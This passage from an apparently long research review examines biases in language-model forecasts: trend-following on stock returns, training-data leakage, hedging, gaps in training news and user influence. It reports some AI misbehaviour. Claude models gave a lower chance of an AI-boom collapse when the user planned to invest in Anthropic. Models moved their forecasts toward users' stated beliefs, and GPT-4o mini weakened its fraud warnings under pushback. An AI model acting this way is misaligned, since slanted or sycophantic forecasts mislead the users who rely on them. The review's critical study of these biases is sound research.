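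A separate test used 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by how well they expected them to do the following week. The researchers had GPT-4o rank the same stocks from twelve weeks of past returns. Both the people and the model predicted that recent winners would keep winning, but those stocks tended to fall back the next week. GPT-4o gave the latest week's returns over ten times as much weight as the previous week's, compared with about three times for the human contestants.

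The researchers measured the optimism only in GPT-4o, although *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, Markus' Academy's summary of Green's talk about the study, attributes it to language models in general. They also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an early version of OpenAI's o1 whether the whole market would rise or fall, and found that these models followed recent trends in much the same way. All four models are now old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

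### Is this hope?

The experiment shows an optimism bias, as defined earlier, but it can't show wishful thinking because the researchers never changed which outcome was desirable. GPT-4o had nothing to gain from a higher return, and the prompt described "a financial asset" without saying whether anyone owned it or had bet against it.

Trend-following could produce some of the optimism if a model also avoids forecasting losses. Suppose that one stock has just gained 6 per cent and another has lost 4. A model that simply repeats the latest return will make forecasts that average +1, the same as the returns, so they are not biased on average. But if the model has also learned that investors expect to make money, and never forecasts a loss, its forecasts become 6 and 0, which average +3. GPT-4o behaved somewhat like this, since fewer than 1 per cent of its forecasts were negative. This can't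 be the whole explanation, because its median forecast was also too high, and raising negative forecasts to zero would not change a median that was already positive.

The training text is another possible source. American shares rose over most of the past century, and people wrote much of the text about them while prices were rising. A model that learned from this text that stocks usually do well might, without any emotion involved, expect high returns from any series of numbers labelled as returns. The writers may also have been hopeful, so the model could have learned from their hopes as well as from the market's record, and the experiment can't separate the two.

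Some results are hard to explain by any kind of hope. A hopeful forecaster would probably exaggerate the chance of a huge gain, but GPT-4o underestimated it. When the researchers relabelled the stock returns as changes in companies' cash flow, the model followed recent trends just as closely, which suggests that it generally treats sequences of numbers this way. The chart results are stronger evidence against hope. GPT-4o's forecasts were above the past average when it saw a bar chart of monthly returns, and significantly below it when it saw a line chart of prices. The difference was 1.76 percentage points a month, nearly three times the original gap between its forecasts and the past average. A desire for high returns should not produce below-average forecasts when the chart changes. People also respond to the type of chart, but in the study that Chen, Green and colleagues were following,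 price charts made them more optimistic.

### When the model already knows the outcome

Researchers often test models on events that have already happened, because waiting for new ones takes months, but the models' training data may include the outcomes. Recent models can recall many of them. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to recall the results of 1,300 betting markets from 2023 and 2024. Each answer earned 1 point if the outcome and details were right, half a point if only the outcome was right, and nothing if it was wrong. Average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.87, depending on the model and topic.

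Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) explains that a model's forecasts may still benefit from knowledge of later events, even when its reasoning doesn't mention them.

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, devised a way to detect whether a model's forecasts use information it was told to ignore. They gave a model American interest-rate, growth and inflation figures from May 2005, told it to use no other information from after May 2002, and asked for the interest rate a year ahead. Then they asked again with the dates changed so that the same figures seemed to come from early 2030. A model that followed the instruction should give the same spread of answers both times, because the figures and the permitted information are the same. If the answers differ, the model is probably using information from its training data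 about 2005 and 2006.

The researchers did this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, collecting 100 answers for each version of a prompt. All three models they tested, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed both this test and a second version that allowed them to use everything known up to the date of the forecast. Failure on the second version is harder to interpret, because a model might draw on what officials were saying in 2005 without using the outcome, and it has no such background for 2030. The date itself might also affect a model's answers, perhaps through an association between 2030 and science fiction. But the differences between one future date and another were mostly much smaller.

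A model that already knows the outcome will usually appear less biased, because its forecast moves closer to the truth. Chen, Green and colleagues note that if GPT-4o had remembered the returns in their study, it should have been less optimistic. They also repeated the ranking test, but not the optimism test, on returns from 2024, after the model's training data ended, and found the same trend-following.

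A vague memory of past events could instead make a model's forecasts lean hopeful or fearful. When Eliseev and Seleznev gave their models the figures for November 2008, during the financial crisis, the forecasts differed significantly depending on whether the date was real or fake. A model that remembers the crisis but not the monthly figures might make forecasts that are too pessimistic for months that turned out well, and this would look like fear.

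Information about outcomes can also leak through the material researchers provide. *ForecastGym* (2026) had a Gemini model forecast past events using two search engines set to exclude later pages. Its Brier scores were 0.137 and 0.080, far better than any model or the betting market achieved with evidence collected before the outcome. With that earlier evidence, none of the models beat the market.

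The choice of questions can also reveal outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes this problem in questions about the past that researchers write from later news reports. Companies that have closed get less coverage, so researchers write fewer questions about them. The surviving companies are more likely to have done well, which could make a model that gives hopeful forecasts look accurate.

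One remedy is to train models only on text from before the events. The *DatedGPT* (2026) project does this with a separate model for each year. In a test of trading on news headlines, a version trained on later text had a Sharpe ratio (a measure of return relative to risk) of 3.65, compared with 3.20 for the versions that weren't. But training so many models is expensive, and Eliseev and Seleznev note that existing models of this kind are far smaller than the leading ones. Asking about events that haven't happened yet, as Metaculus does, avoids the problem altogether.

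### When most answers are "no"

Forecasting questions often ask whether something will change by a deadline, and often it doesn't. A model that hedges because it is uncertain can therefore look hopeful or fearful, depending on whether the change would be good or bad. Suppose that 20 per cent of proposed treaties are signed on time, and a model that knows little about them gives each a 35 per cent chance. It overestimates the rate by 15 percentage points, which looks like hope if we think of treaties as good. The same error on questions about whether wars will start would look like fear.

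Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested four Claude models on up to 1,500 questions from the betting site Polymarket that resolved after mid-2025, giving them only the text of each question. The models' Brier scores were between 0.183 and 0.192, not much better than the score of about 0.216 from always forecasting the overall rate of "yes", which suggests that a model may add little without access to news. A constant forecast at the overall rate $r$ scores $r(1-r)$, so the outcomes must have split roughly 32 to 68 one way or the other. If 32 per cent were "yes", a forecaster who always answered 50 would have a lean of +18 points without any hopeful bias.

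Asking each question in reverse helps to identify yes-saying, but not hedging. If a treaty has a 20 per cent chance of being signed, a model that hedges towards 50 per cent might give it a 35 per cent chance of being signed and, when asked the reverse, a 65 per cent chance of not being signed. These answers are consistent with each other, but they overestimate the good outcome and underestimate the bad one, just as an optimist's would.

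Researchers could distinguish hedging from hopefulness by asking about good and bad events with the same base rate. Suppose one in five treaties is signed and one in five feared wars breaks out. A model that hedges by giving probabilities near 50% would overestimate both, while a hopeful model would overestimate the treaties and underestimate the wars. A model biased toward answering yes would also overestimate both, so researchers would still need reversed questions, such as whether a treaty will go unsigned, to distinguish that bias from hedging.

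Such a test needs many questions because a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.16 typically misses by about 0.4 on each one. With 150 good events and 150 bad ones, the margin of error on the difference between the two leans would be about plus or minus nine percentage points. That would be enough to detect the hopeful forecaster's 20-point difference in the table, but not a five-point one. With 3,000 questions instead of 300, the margin would shrink to about three points.

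## Does a slant come from human writing or from later training?

Human writing and later training can each produce a slant, and so can text that a user supplies with a question. In one study, English-language news and commentary raised models' estimates of Russian advances in Ukraine. In another, ChatGPT was too optimistic about Chinese companies, apparently because its training text left out much of the bad news about them. Post-training changes how readily a model answers yes, but the main comparison of models before and after post-training can't show whether their forecasts became more optimistic. None of these studies shows that a model picked up the hopes or fears of the people who wrote its training text.

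### Swapping the second stage of training

The cleanest test would be to pretrain one model on several different bodies of text and then give every version the same post-training. Because that is expensive, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, varied the post-training instead. They took the base versions of two small open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each on the instruction data (example requests with good answers) that had turned it into an assistant, and separately on the other model's data. They ran each combination three times with different random settings, then tested the results for 32 biases, such as giving a higher estimate after seeing an irrelevant high number.

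Models that share instruction data should have similar biases if that data caused them, while models that share a base should have similar biases if pretraining did. Itzhak and colleagues tested this with a score that runs from −1 to 1 and rises when the models in a group are more like each other than like those outside it. The score was 0.104 when the models were grouped by base, 0.028 when grouped by instruction data, and 0.014 when grouped at random. Pretraining therefore mattered more, though 0.104 is still low, and models with the same base often differed considerably. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained showed the same pattern.

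A bias may not come from a single stage of training. One test measured whether a believable conclusion sways a model's judgement of an argument's logic. The base versions of OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero. After their original instruction training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored +0.50. When the instruction data was swapped, most versions still leaned the same way as the original instruction-trained version of their base model. So the bias appeared only after instruction training, but the base model largely determined its direction.

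This is the most direct evidence that pretraining matters, but it doesn't show that models pick up optimism from human writing. OLMo and T5 differ in internal design as well as training text. The second stage used only worked examples, without the rewards for preferred answers that might teach a model to be encouraging. The comparison also pools 32 biases, most of which have little to do with hope or fear.

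Cho and Koshiyama argue indirectly that the slant does not come from human writing. Earlier research found that everyday writing is more positive in some languages than in others. A model that had absorbed this pattern should be more optimistic in those languages, but average scores in OptimismBench barely changed with the language. However, the score measures yes-saying, so it could easily miss a difference in optimism between languages.

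### What ChatGPT had missed about Chinese companies

Gaps in a model's training text can also cause a slant. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) asked ChatGPT 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, to predict the share prices of 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The target date was 31 December 2024, about six months after both models' training data ended. ChatGPT's forecasts were on average 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, a difference equal to 12.5 per cent of the average actual price. ChatGPT also predicted higher earnings and described the companies in more positive language.

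We estimate that ChatGPT's forecasts were about 14 per cent too high on average and DeepSeek's about 1 per cent too high. The two models' forecasts together averaged 20.76 yuan, while the actual prices averaged 19.28. Since both models forecast every company, the 2.4 yuan gap between their averages implies about 21.97 for ChatGPT and 19.55 for DeepSeek.

This is an optimism bias as defined earlier, but the evidence comes from a single date. All these companies trade in the same national market, so a general rise or fall during those six months would have changed the result for both models. Zhang (2026), in a discussion also titled *When LLMs Go Abroad*, asks for tests with other dates and pairs of models. Zhang also estimates that DeepSeek, the more accurate of the two, missed the actual price by an average of 8.8 yuan, more than three times the gap between the models.

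Cao and colleagues think ChatGPT was more optimistic than DeepSeek because it was trained on less Chinese news. Over the two years before the forecasts, the average company appeared in 27 articles in a database of Chinese financial news, compared with fewer than two in a database of American news. The Chinese articles were negative more often than positive, while the American ones leaned slightly positive. To test this explanation, the researchers gave both models summaries of all the Chinese articles about each company. ChatGPT's price forecasts fell by about 3.2 yuan, DeepSeek's hardly changed, and the remaining gap between them was too small to distinguish from zero.

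Bad news lowers most forecasts, so that result alone could also arise if ChatGPT responds more strongly than DeepSeek to anything in its prompt. But other results also suggest that missing news is the cause. The gap in price forecasts was about 30 per cent smaller for Chinese companies also listed in the United States, where they get more coverage, and there was no significant gap for 5,844 American companies. The most informative result is that the direction of the gap depended on which news was missing. ChatGPT was more optimistic than DeepSeek about companies whose bad news appeared mainly in Chinese outlets, and slightly more pessimistic about companies whose good news appeared mainly there. If ChatGPT were just more optimistic in general, its forecasts would have been higher for both groups.

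Post-training could still have taught ChatGPT to be upbeat about anything that sounds Chinese. Cao and colleagues tested this on 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names and found no significant gap. Zhang finds this test puzzling, because if a model will forecast the share price of a company that doesn't exist, its forecasts for real companies may not depend on company news either. Zhang also suggests that the models might differ because DeepSeek has more contact with Chinese users. But adding news to the prompt wouldn't obviously remove such a difference, so missing news is still the better explanation.

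Human investors tend to favour shares from their own country, a habit known as home bias. Cao and colleagues describe ChatGPT's optimism about Chinese companies as a reversal of this habit, and conclude that models' biases need not mirror human psychology. The reversal is doubtful because, as Zhang points out, home bias concerns how one investor treats domestic and foreign companies, whereas this study compared two models' views of the same companies. The broader conclusion is more plausible, because if a shortage of articles caused the optimism, ChatGPT could become too optimistic even if none of the writers in its training data were optimistic.

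### News about the war in Ukraine

Text in the prompt is easier to study than training text, because researchers can add or remove it and ask the same question again. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues did this in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026), using 111 questions about Ukraine from the betting site Polymarket. Sixty-five were about territory, typically whether one side would control a town by a certain date, and 46 were about diplomacy. Four models predicted how the market price would change over the following hours and days, on about eight dates per question, for a total of about 93,000 predictions.

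The most basic prompt contained a description of the market and its recent prices. A fuller version added English-language news articles, a price chart, a map of the front and comments from Polymarket traders. The fullest version also included Ukrainian military sources, such as soldiers' and analysts' posts on Telegram. The table shows how many percentage points the predictions for territorial questions were above the market price a week later. A positive number means the model overestimated the price of a Russian capture.

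| Model | Market data only | English material added | Ukrainian sources also added | Upward shifts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.8 | +2.3 | +2.0 | 28.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.0 | +3.4 | +3.3 | 36.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | +3.2 | +4.6 | +4.3 | 29.1% |
| Average of the three | +2.0 | +3.4 | +3.2 | |

The English material raised the average error from 2.0 to 3.4 points. The increase was statistically significant for Gemini Pro and GPT-5-mini but not for Gemini Flash. When the material moved a prediction towards Russian capture, the move was wrong 64 to 72 per cent of the time. Khandoga and colleagues compare this with the 50 per cent expected by chance and conclude that English-language coverage misleads the models.

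To show that the news misled the models, the researchers would need to compare the error rate with how often prices fell overall, rather than with a coin toss. Only 3 of the 65 territorial questions resolved "yes", so the price of almost every "yes" bet eventually fell to zero, and prices probably fell in more weeks than they rose. Suppose the price fell in 70 per cent of the weeks. A model that raised its predictions at random would be wrong 70 per cent of the time, even if the news had no slant.

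The same problem affects their control. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had training data that extended past the events and predicted them more accurately than the others did. But when the English material raised its predictions, the change was right only 27.9 per cent of the time. Khandoga and colleagues take this as evidence that the text caused the errors, rather than gaps in the models' training data. But if falling prices caused most of the errors, every model would have a similar error rate regardless of its training data. Falling prices would also explain why the other three models did better when the researchers kept only their downward predictions.

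Even the 2.0-point error without any news may not be a bias from training. A forecaster who always predicted that the price would stay the same would overestimate it by the average weekly fall. Consistent with this, the models' average error was −0.3 points for predictions six hours ahead and reached +2.0 only at seven days.

The *increase* of 1.4 points is more reliable, because the models, questions and dates were the same with and without the added material. It probably made the forecasts worse, because Polymarket's prices already overstated Russian captures by 3.5 points compared with what happened, and the models' forecasts were higher still. But this comparison, too, depends on very few events. One more capture would have raised the share of "yes" outcomes by 1.5 points, and two or three more would have roughly eliminated the market's error.

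It is less clear that the articles were responsible. Gemini Pro's error was 3.5 per cent larger than that of a no-change forecast when it had only market data, 5.9 per cent larger with the articles, and 15.5 per cent larger with the articles, chart, map and traders' comments together. Most of the increase therefore came when the chart, map and comments were added. The English material also raised Pro's predictions about five times as much as Gemini Flash's, although Khandoga and colleagues say the two models share the same training data. They suggest that Pro's longer reasoning amplifies whatever slant is in the text.

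Questions about diplomacy served as a placebo test. The English material didn't make those predictions worse, and it slightly improved Gemini Flash's, so extra text is not harmful in itself. This would be stronger evidence about the war coverage if we knew that diplomatic prices had fallen as often as territorial ones. The researchers also reversed the territorial questions, asking whether Russia would *fail* to capture a town, and report that wording did not explain their result. They report how often the models gave contradictory answers but not the average shift for the reversed questions, so we can't tell how much of the 1.4 points came from a tendency to answer yes.

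Adding the Ukrainian sources lowered the average error only slightly, from 3.4 to 3.2 points, and the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. On diplomatic questions, these sources increased both Gemini models' errors by almost 6 per cent. The 16 Telegram channels all presented a Ukrainian point of view, so even a larger improvement could have come from one slant offsetting another.

If the English coverage did push the models towards predicting Russian captures, the cause may have been fear in the coverage or simply which events were reported. About 89 per cent of the articles came from Western media, and most of their readers would see a Russian capture as bad news, so the error looks pessimistic. But reporters write more about attacks than about days when the front doesn't move, and a model given many reports of attacks may predict more captures whatever the reporters feel.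 Khandoga and colleagues point out that in the models' written reasoning, "advance into" appeared 77 times near a mention of Russia and never near one of Ukraine. This isn't surprising, since most of the questions were about whether Russia would take a town.

Another example has no obvious connection with hope or fear. The three models gave a 91 to 95 per cent probability that President Zelensky would wear a suit before June, on the grounds that he would be attending a papal funeral. They did not take into account that he had stopped wearing suits as a wartime statement. The control model, which had later information, gave 33 per cent.

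### Copying a bias from a description of it

A model might learn a human bias by reading descriptions of it. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy choices they have just read about, even when the text presents those choices as a mistake.

The first experiment used two made-up currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which the prompt described as equal in value. The models read that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. They then tended to favour Tenits in their own choices, which could be sensible if people had some unstated reason for preferring them. In a second experiment, the models read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This isn't evidence that people like Tenits more, because 12 Tenits are worth more than 11 Tanas. The models still favoured Tenits, about as strongly as before. They did so less often when it meant giving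 up more of the expected payout. In the first experiment, people's preference swayed 37.5 per cent of the choices when following it didn't reduce the expected payout, and 17 per cent when following it halved the payout.

Later experiments were about *loss aversion*, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The models accepted or rejected coin tosses that paid $6 for a win and cost a varying amount for a loss. Yechiam and Tarabeih measured loss aversion with a number called λ, which compares the gain with the largest loss that a model accepts and the smallest that it refuses. If a model accepts a $4 loss but refuses a $5 loss, then

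$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{6}{4} + \frac{6}{5}\right) = 1.35.$$

A λ of 1 means that losses and gains count equally, and a λ of 2 means that losses count double.

In one experiment, the models first read about a fictitious study in which people either avoided losses or took gambles readily. GPT-4o's λ was about 1.24 after reading that people avoided losses and 1.07 after reading that they gambled readily, and Qwen's was 1.74 and about 0.93. The study's size, 10,583 participants or 43, made almost no difference, although a careful reader would trust the smaller study less.

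In the last experiment, the models read abstracts of real papers. One abstract, from a paper that treats loss aversion as a disproportionate reaction to losses, reported a strong effect, with an average λ of 1.96. GPT-4o had a λ of 1.79 after reading it, compared with 1.09 without an abstract and 1.04 after reading one that reported almost no loss aversion. Qwen's λ differed much less between the two abstracts, at 1.17 after the first and 1.05 after the second. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that scientific papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models.

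So the models copied behaviour that the text treated as biased, but the instructions may have encouraged this. Before each abstract, the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided. If that information is only a summary of how people react to losses, a model could reasonably take the instruction as a request to answer as those people would. The control prompt had no such instruction, so it is fairer to compare the abstracts with each other. That comparison shows that the text influenced GPT-4o's choices a lot, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o had adopted the bias or was following the instruction.

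The researchers put all of this text in the prompt, so the experiments don't show that a model learns biases in the same way during pretraining. If it does, training on Weinstein's and Sharot's papers on human optimism could make models more optimistic, but the probabilities they state might not change. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested only choices, and the card experiments on people showed that a bias in choices need not carry over to stated probabilities.

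### Base models and chat models

The most direct way to study the effect of post-training is to ask a model the same questions before and after it. Cho and Koshiyama did this with eleven pairs of base and chat models, using the OptimismBench scenarios. The table gives the sum of each model's answers about the good and the bad outcome (its Skew plus 100). A sum above 100 indicates yes-saying.

| Model | Base total | Chat total | Change | Base answers that researchers could read |
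|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 114.6 | 109.0 | −5.6 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 87.6 | 78.6 | −9.1 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100.4 | 84.5 | −15.9 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 116.1 | 102.1 | −14.0 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 116.1 | 99.9 | −16.2 | at least 91% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.3 | 107.3 | +40.9 | at least 91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93.6 | 118.7 | +25.1 | at least 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 101.9 | 121.9 | +20.0 | 58–63% |
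| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.9 | 112.2 | +15.2 | 58–63% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 82.5 | 136.0 | +53.5 | at least 99% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 108.0 | 105.2 | −2.8 | 10.6% |

(Some changes differ by 0.1 from the totals because of rounding.)

The total fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training determines whether a model is optimistic or pessimistic, and that the direction depends on the model family. But the totals show only that post-training made the Qwen models less inclined to say yes and the Llama models more so. Cho and Koshiyama did not publish these models' separate averages for good and bad outcomes, so it is unclear whether the forecasts also became more hopeful.

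They also describe Qwen's post-training as reducing bias in all five pairs, but a lower total is better only if it is closer to 100. The totals for three of the Qwen models moved closer to 100 and two moved further away, including the total for Qwen3-4B, whose answers had been almost perfectly consistent before post-training. Among the Llama models, only the smallest became more consistent.

Base models are hard to test this way because they continue text rather than answer questions, and the prompt required a strict computer-readable format. The researchers could read only about 60 per cent of the answers from the two Llama 3.1 base models, and about 10 per cent from Mistral's. They say the Llama failures were related to formatting, not to whether the outcome was good or bad. That makes it less likely that the missing answers skewed the Llama results, but a base model can also produce a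 well-formatted number that has little to do with the scenario. If the smallest base models often did this, part of the change after post-training would come from learning to answer the question at all. This might explain why the change in the Llama family shrank from 41 points in the smallest model to 15 in the largest.

The consistency within families is suggestive but not conclusive. If each pair were equally likely to move up or down, the chance of five falls in a row would be 1 in 32, and of four rises in a row 1 in 16. But models in a family often share training methods, so they aren't really separate tests. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Llama's developers rewarded helpful answers while Qwen's gave more weight to truthful ones, but have not tested this.

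A different comparison found almost no effect of post-training. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) had twelve models judge whether machine-learning research proposals had sound methods. On average, the models approved 74 per cent of the proposals that expert reviewers had rated as weak. The researchers call this optimism bias. The base and instruction-trained versions of one Qwen model each rejected about 19 per cent of the weak proposals, so in that model, at least, the leniency was there before instruction training.

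The models' leniency may not come from hope, though. When Ho and colleagues told the twelve models to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, the approval rate for weak proposals fell to 20 per cent, but the rate for sound ones also fell, from 92 to 36 per cent. GPT-5.4 rejected everything. The stricter instruction mostly made the models reject more proposals, without making them much better at telling weak ones from sound ones.

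### Is any of this emotional?

Loss aversion is the bias here with the clearest link to emotion, because many people dread losing money more than they enjoy winning it. But GPT-4o's loss aversion changed with the abstract it had just read, so the experiment can't show that the model inherited a lasting dread of losses from human writing. In the study of Chinese companies, missing facts explain the optimism well enough without emotion. Emotion is a more plausible influence in the Ukraine study, since war reporting can convey fear or defiance as well as facts. But the researchers added the facts and the tone together, and separating their effects would have required giving the models both an alarmed and a calm account of the same events.

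## Do models expect what they are told to want?

Models mostly don't expect what they are told to want, unless they are playing a character who would. Some models raise the chance of an outcome that their character wants, but this may be accurate role-play rather than a bias in their own forecasts. Models also move their forecasts towards what a user believes, but there is only weak evidence that they move them towards what a user hopes. The best evidence of something like wishful thinking involves preferences that the models seem to have picked up in training. In one experiment, Claude models rated a collapse of the AI boom as less likely when the user planned to invest in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user planned to invest in another AI company.

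### A character who wants to win

Yongsatianchot and Marsella ran a test much like Irwin's card experiment, keeping the odds the same and changing the stakes. In one scenario, a game-show contestant draws a ball from an urn of pink and blue balls in unknown proportions. The host says the chance of drawing blue is 50 per cent, according to 100 simulations. Depending on the version, drawing blue wins the contestant $10,000 or $100, loses them one of those amounts, or has no effect because it is a practice round. The model then gives the probability of drawing blue.

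The other scenarios were a hurricane approaching Florida, an American football match, and a match of quidditch, the fictional sport from Harry Potter. The researchers also varied the stated chance (25, 50 or 75 per cent) and ran every combination ten times on four models from early 2025. Some prompts gave the model no role, while others told it to imagine being in the situation or to answer as Taylor, a 45-year-old professional living in Florida.

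When the models were given no role, they repeated the announced chance. When they answered as Taylor, two of them clearly favoured the outcome Taylor wanted, but only in sport. The table shows these results and then those of a second experiment, in which the researchers told the model to let Taylor's emotions guide the answer and added that Taylor felt "really hopeful".

| Model and scenario | Announced chance | Taylor badly wants the outcome | Taylor badly wants to avoid it |
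|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, football | 50 | 66.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3, quidditch | 50 | 62.5 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek V3, quidditch | 25 | 40.0 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek V3, quidditch | 75 | 82.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Opus 3, urn, hopeful | 50 | 65.7 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, urn, hopeful | 50 | 61.5 | 38.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking, urn, hopeful | 50 | 52.5 | 45.0 |

The drop from 75 to 26 is suspiciously large. Taylor's own team had a 25 per cent chance in that match, so DeepSeek may have answered about the wrong team, although it didn't make that mistake when the announced chance was 25. The other differences are too large to be chance variation between runs. But ten runs of one prompt can't show whether different wording would give the same result, and Yongsatianchot and Marsella did not test this systematically.

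The paper concludes that models lack a bias that people show even in abstract games of chance, citing Irwin's experiment. But Irwin asked for yes-or-no predictions. Desire hardly affects the probabilities that people state for such games, so the models' answers about the urn may be much like people's.

The experiment also left little room for wishful thinking, because the prompt supplied the answer, as it did in some of Cho and Koshiyama's control questions. If Kunda is right that desire affects beliefs mainly when the evidence is ambiguous, a better test would describe two teams' injuries, form and past results without giving a percentage. Yongsatianchot and Marsella tried to vary the ambiguity by basing the announced chance on either 100 or 10,000 simulations, but this made no difference to the models.

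The hurricane scenario is even weaker. In the version meant to make a hit desirable, Taylor has already paid to evacuate. Someone in that position might feel foolish if the storm missed, but would probably still want it to miss.

### Bias or good acting?

Sonnet's 66.5 per cent is an error if the question is how likely the team is to win. But the researchers had told Sonnet to answer as a die-hard fan, and such a fan might well say 66, so 50 would follow that instruction less well.

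Two results suggest that the models were acting. The same models gave 50 per cent when they had no role, so they could still report the odds correctly. In the urn scenario, clear wishful thinking appeared only after the researchers asked for human emotion and described Taylor as hopeful. The word "hopeful" affected even the practice round, where Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.5 and Opus 3 all put the chance of blue above 50 per cent and mentioned feeling optimistic. A desire for blue can't explain this, because Taylor had nothing to gain or lose in that round.

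A simple check would be to ask the model, after it has answered as Taylor, what probability it would give a bookmaker. A return to 50 per cent would mean it had been playing a role, while an answer still at 66 would mean the role had affected its own forecast too. The distinction matters less to someone using a product whose developer has given the model a cheerful persona, since that person may read an in-character answer as a sincere forecast.

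### Political motives without a persona

Psychologists often study motivated reasoning through politics, where people have a side to defend. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four such experiments on ten chat models without assigning them personas. The original studies, published between 2013 and 2016, together had 8,558 participants. In one, people read about an energy law. Some learned that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which encouraged them to side with their party, and others that they would have to justify their opinion, which was meant to encourage accuracy. The other three studies covered fracking and carbon nanotubes, oil drilling and immigration, and taxes and education.

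For each study, Pate and colleagues ranked the experimental conditions by how much support people expressed, or how far that support shifted, and compared the ranking with each model's. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The results ranged from −0.26 to 0.53. Only 3 of 22 differed significantly from zero, and none counted as a strong match.

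There should have been 40 results, but many models refused to give an opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5 left too many questions unanswered to be included in any of the four comparisons of opinions. Refusals also depended on the condition. In the energy study, the older Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer only when the prompt mentioned justifying a party affiliation. Asking models for reasons before their answers reduced refusals but did not make their opinions more like people's.

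These experiments provide little evidence about whether models *can* reason towards a preferred conclusion. A model without a persona has no party affiliation, so asking it to justify one gives it no position to defend. The experiments also measured support for policies, and a person can change which policies they support without changing what they expect to happen.

Giving a model a persona may give it a motive it otherwise lacks. Pate and colleagues contrast their findings with a 2025 study by Dash and colleagues, in which models given traits such as a political affiliation showed patterns resembling human motivated reasoning. But when Pate and colleagues repeated the fracking and nanotube study with personas that included party, ideology, age and income, the models still did not follow the human pattern, and every correlation was below 0.24. An effect would have been hard to find in that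 study, because the models without personas had supported both technologies in almost every condition.

### A user who hopes

A user can influence a forecast by stating a belief, which is different from expressing a hope. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, asked nine recent models about seven possible developments, such as a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease or a crewed landing on Mars, both by 2040. They asked each question alone, then with a sentence from a user who worked in the field and expected the development, and then with a sentence from a user in the field who doubted it.

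They measured each shift as a share of the largest shift possible. If a model's usual answer is $B$, a believer can raise it by at most $100 - B$ points and a sceptic can lower it by at most $B$. Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini moved 1 to 7 per cent of the way towards 100 with believers, and 22 to 34 per cent of the way towards 0 with sceptics. If a model normally gives the Alzheimer's treatment a 60 per cent chance, hearing from a believer would raise that to at most 63, and hearing from a sceptic would lower it to between 40 and 47. DeepSeek moved about halfway in either direction.

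So these models are easily influenced, but three of them mostly towards pessimism. The influence may be reasonable. If a neuroscientist says a treatment is coming sooner than the public realises, her opinion is evidence, and a good forecaster might give it some weight. *BASIL* (2025) therefore compares the effect of a user's prediction with that of the same prediction from an unnamed outsider. Models may still give users too much weight. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research by Atwell and colleagues in which models moved further towards users' beliefs than the rules of probability justify.

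Phan and colleagues also tested a case closer to hope. A user says they are thinking of investing in an AI company, which will pay off only if the AI bubble doesn't burst soon. The user then asks how likely the bubble is to burst within five years. Models gave lower estimates than when asked the question alone, which looks like wishful thinking on the user's behalf.

But in an earlier trial, every model also lowered its estimate for a short-seller, who profits when prices fall and would therefore want the bubble to burst. Mentioning any investment may lower the estimate, perhaps because the model becomes more sceptical of the user's plans or because talk of investing suggests a healthier market. Users' hopes would seem to matter only if the estimate fell further for investors than for short-sellers. Phan and colleagues also chose the seven technology forecasts because models had changed their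 answers to them in earlier trials, so the results don't show how often users sway forecasts in general.

In another experiment, users' enthusiasm did not weaken models' warnings about fraud. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, had seven models advise investors on twelve opportunities, from ordinary index funds to outright frauds. Half of the investors asked neutrally and half were already enthusiastic. On a scale from 0 to 5, the models' warnings about the frauds averaged 4.57 for neutral investors and 4.64 for enthusiastic ones. Powdthavee had preregistered a prediction that enthusiastic investors would get weaker warnings.

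Investors weakened GPT-4o mini's warnings more by pushing back than by starting out enthusiastic. When they pushed back in a second message, its warnings weakened by an average of 2.33 points, while Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger. The pushback was the same whether the investor had started out neutral or enthusiastic, and the first message made little difference to the size of the drop. GPT-4o mini was therefore giving in to pressure rather than adopting the investor's initial hope.

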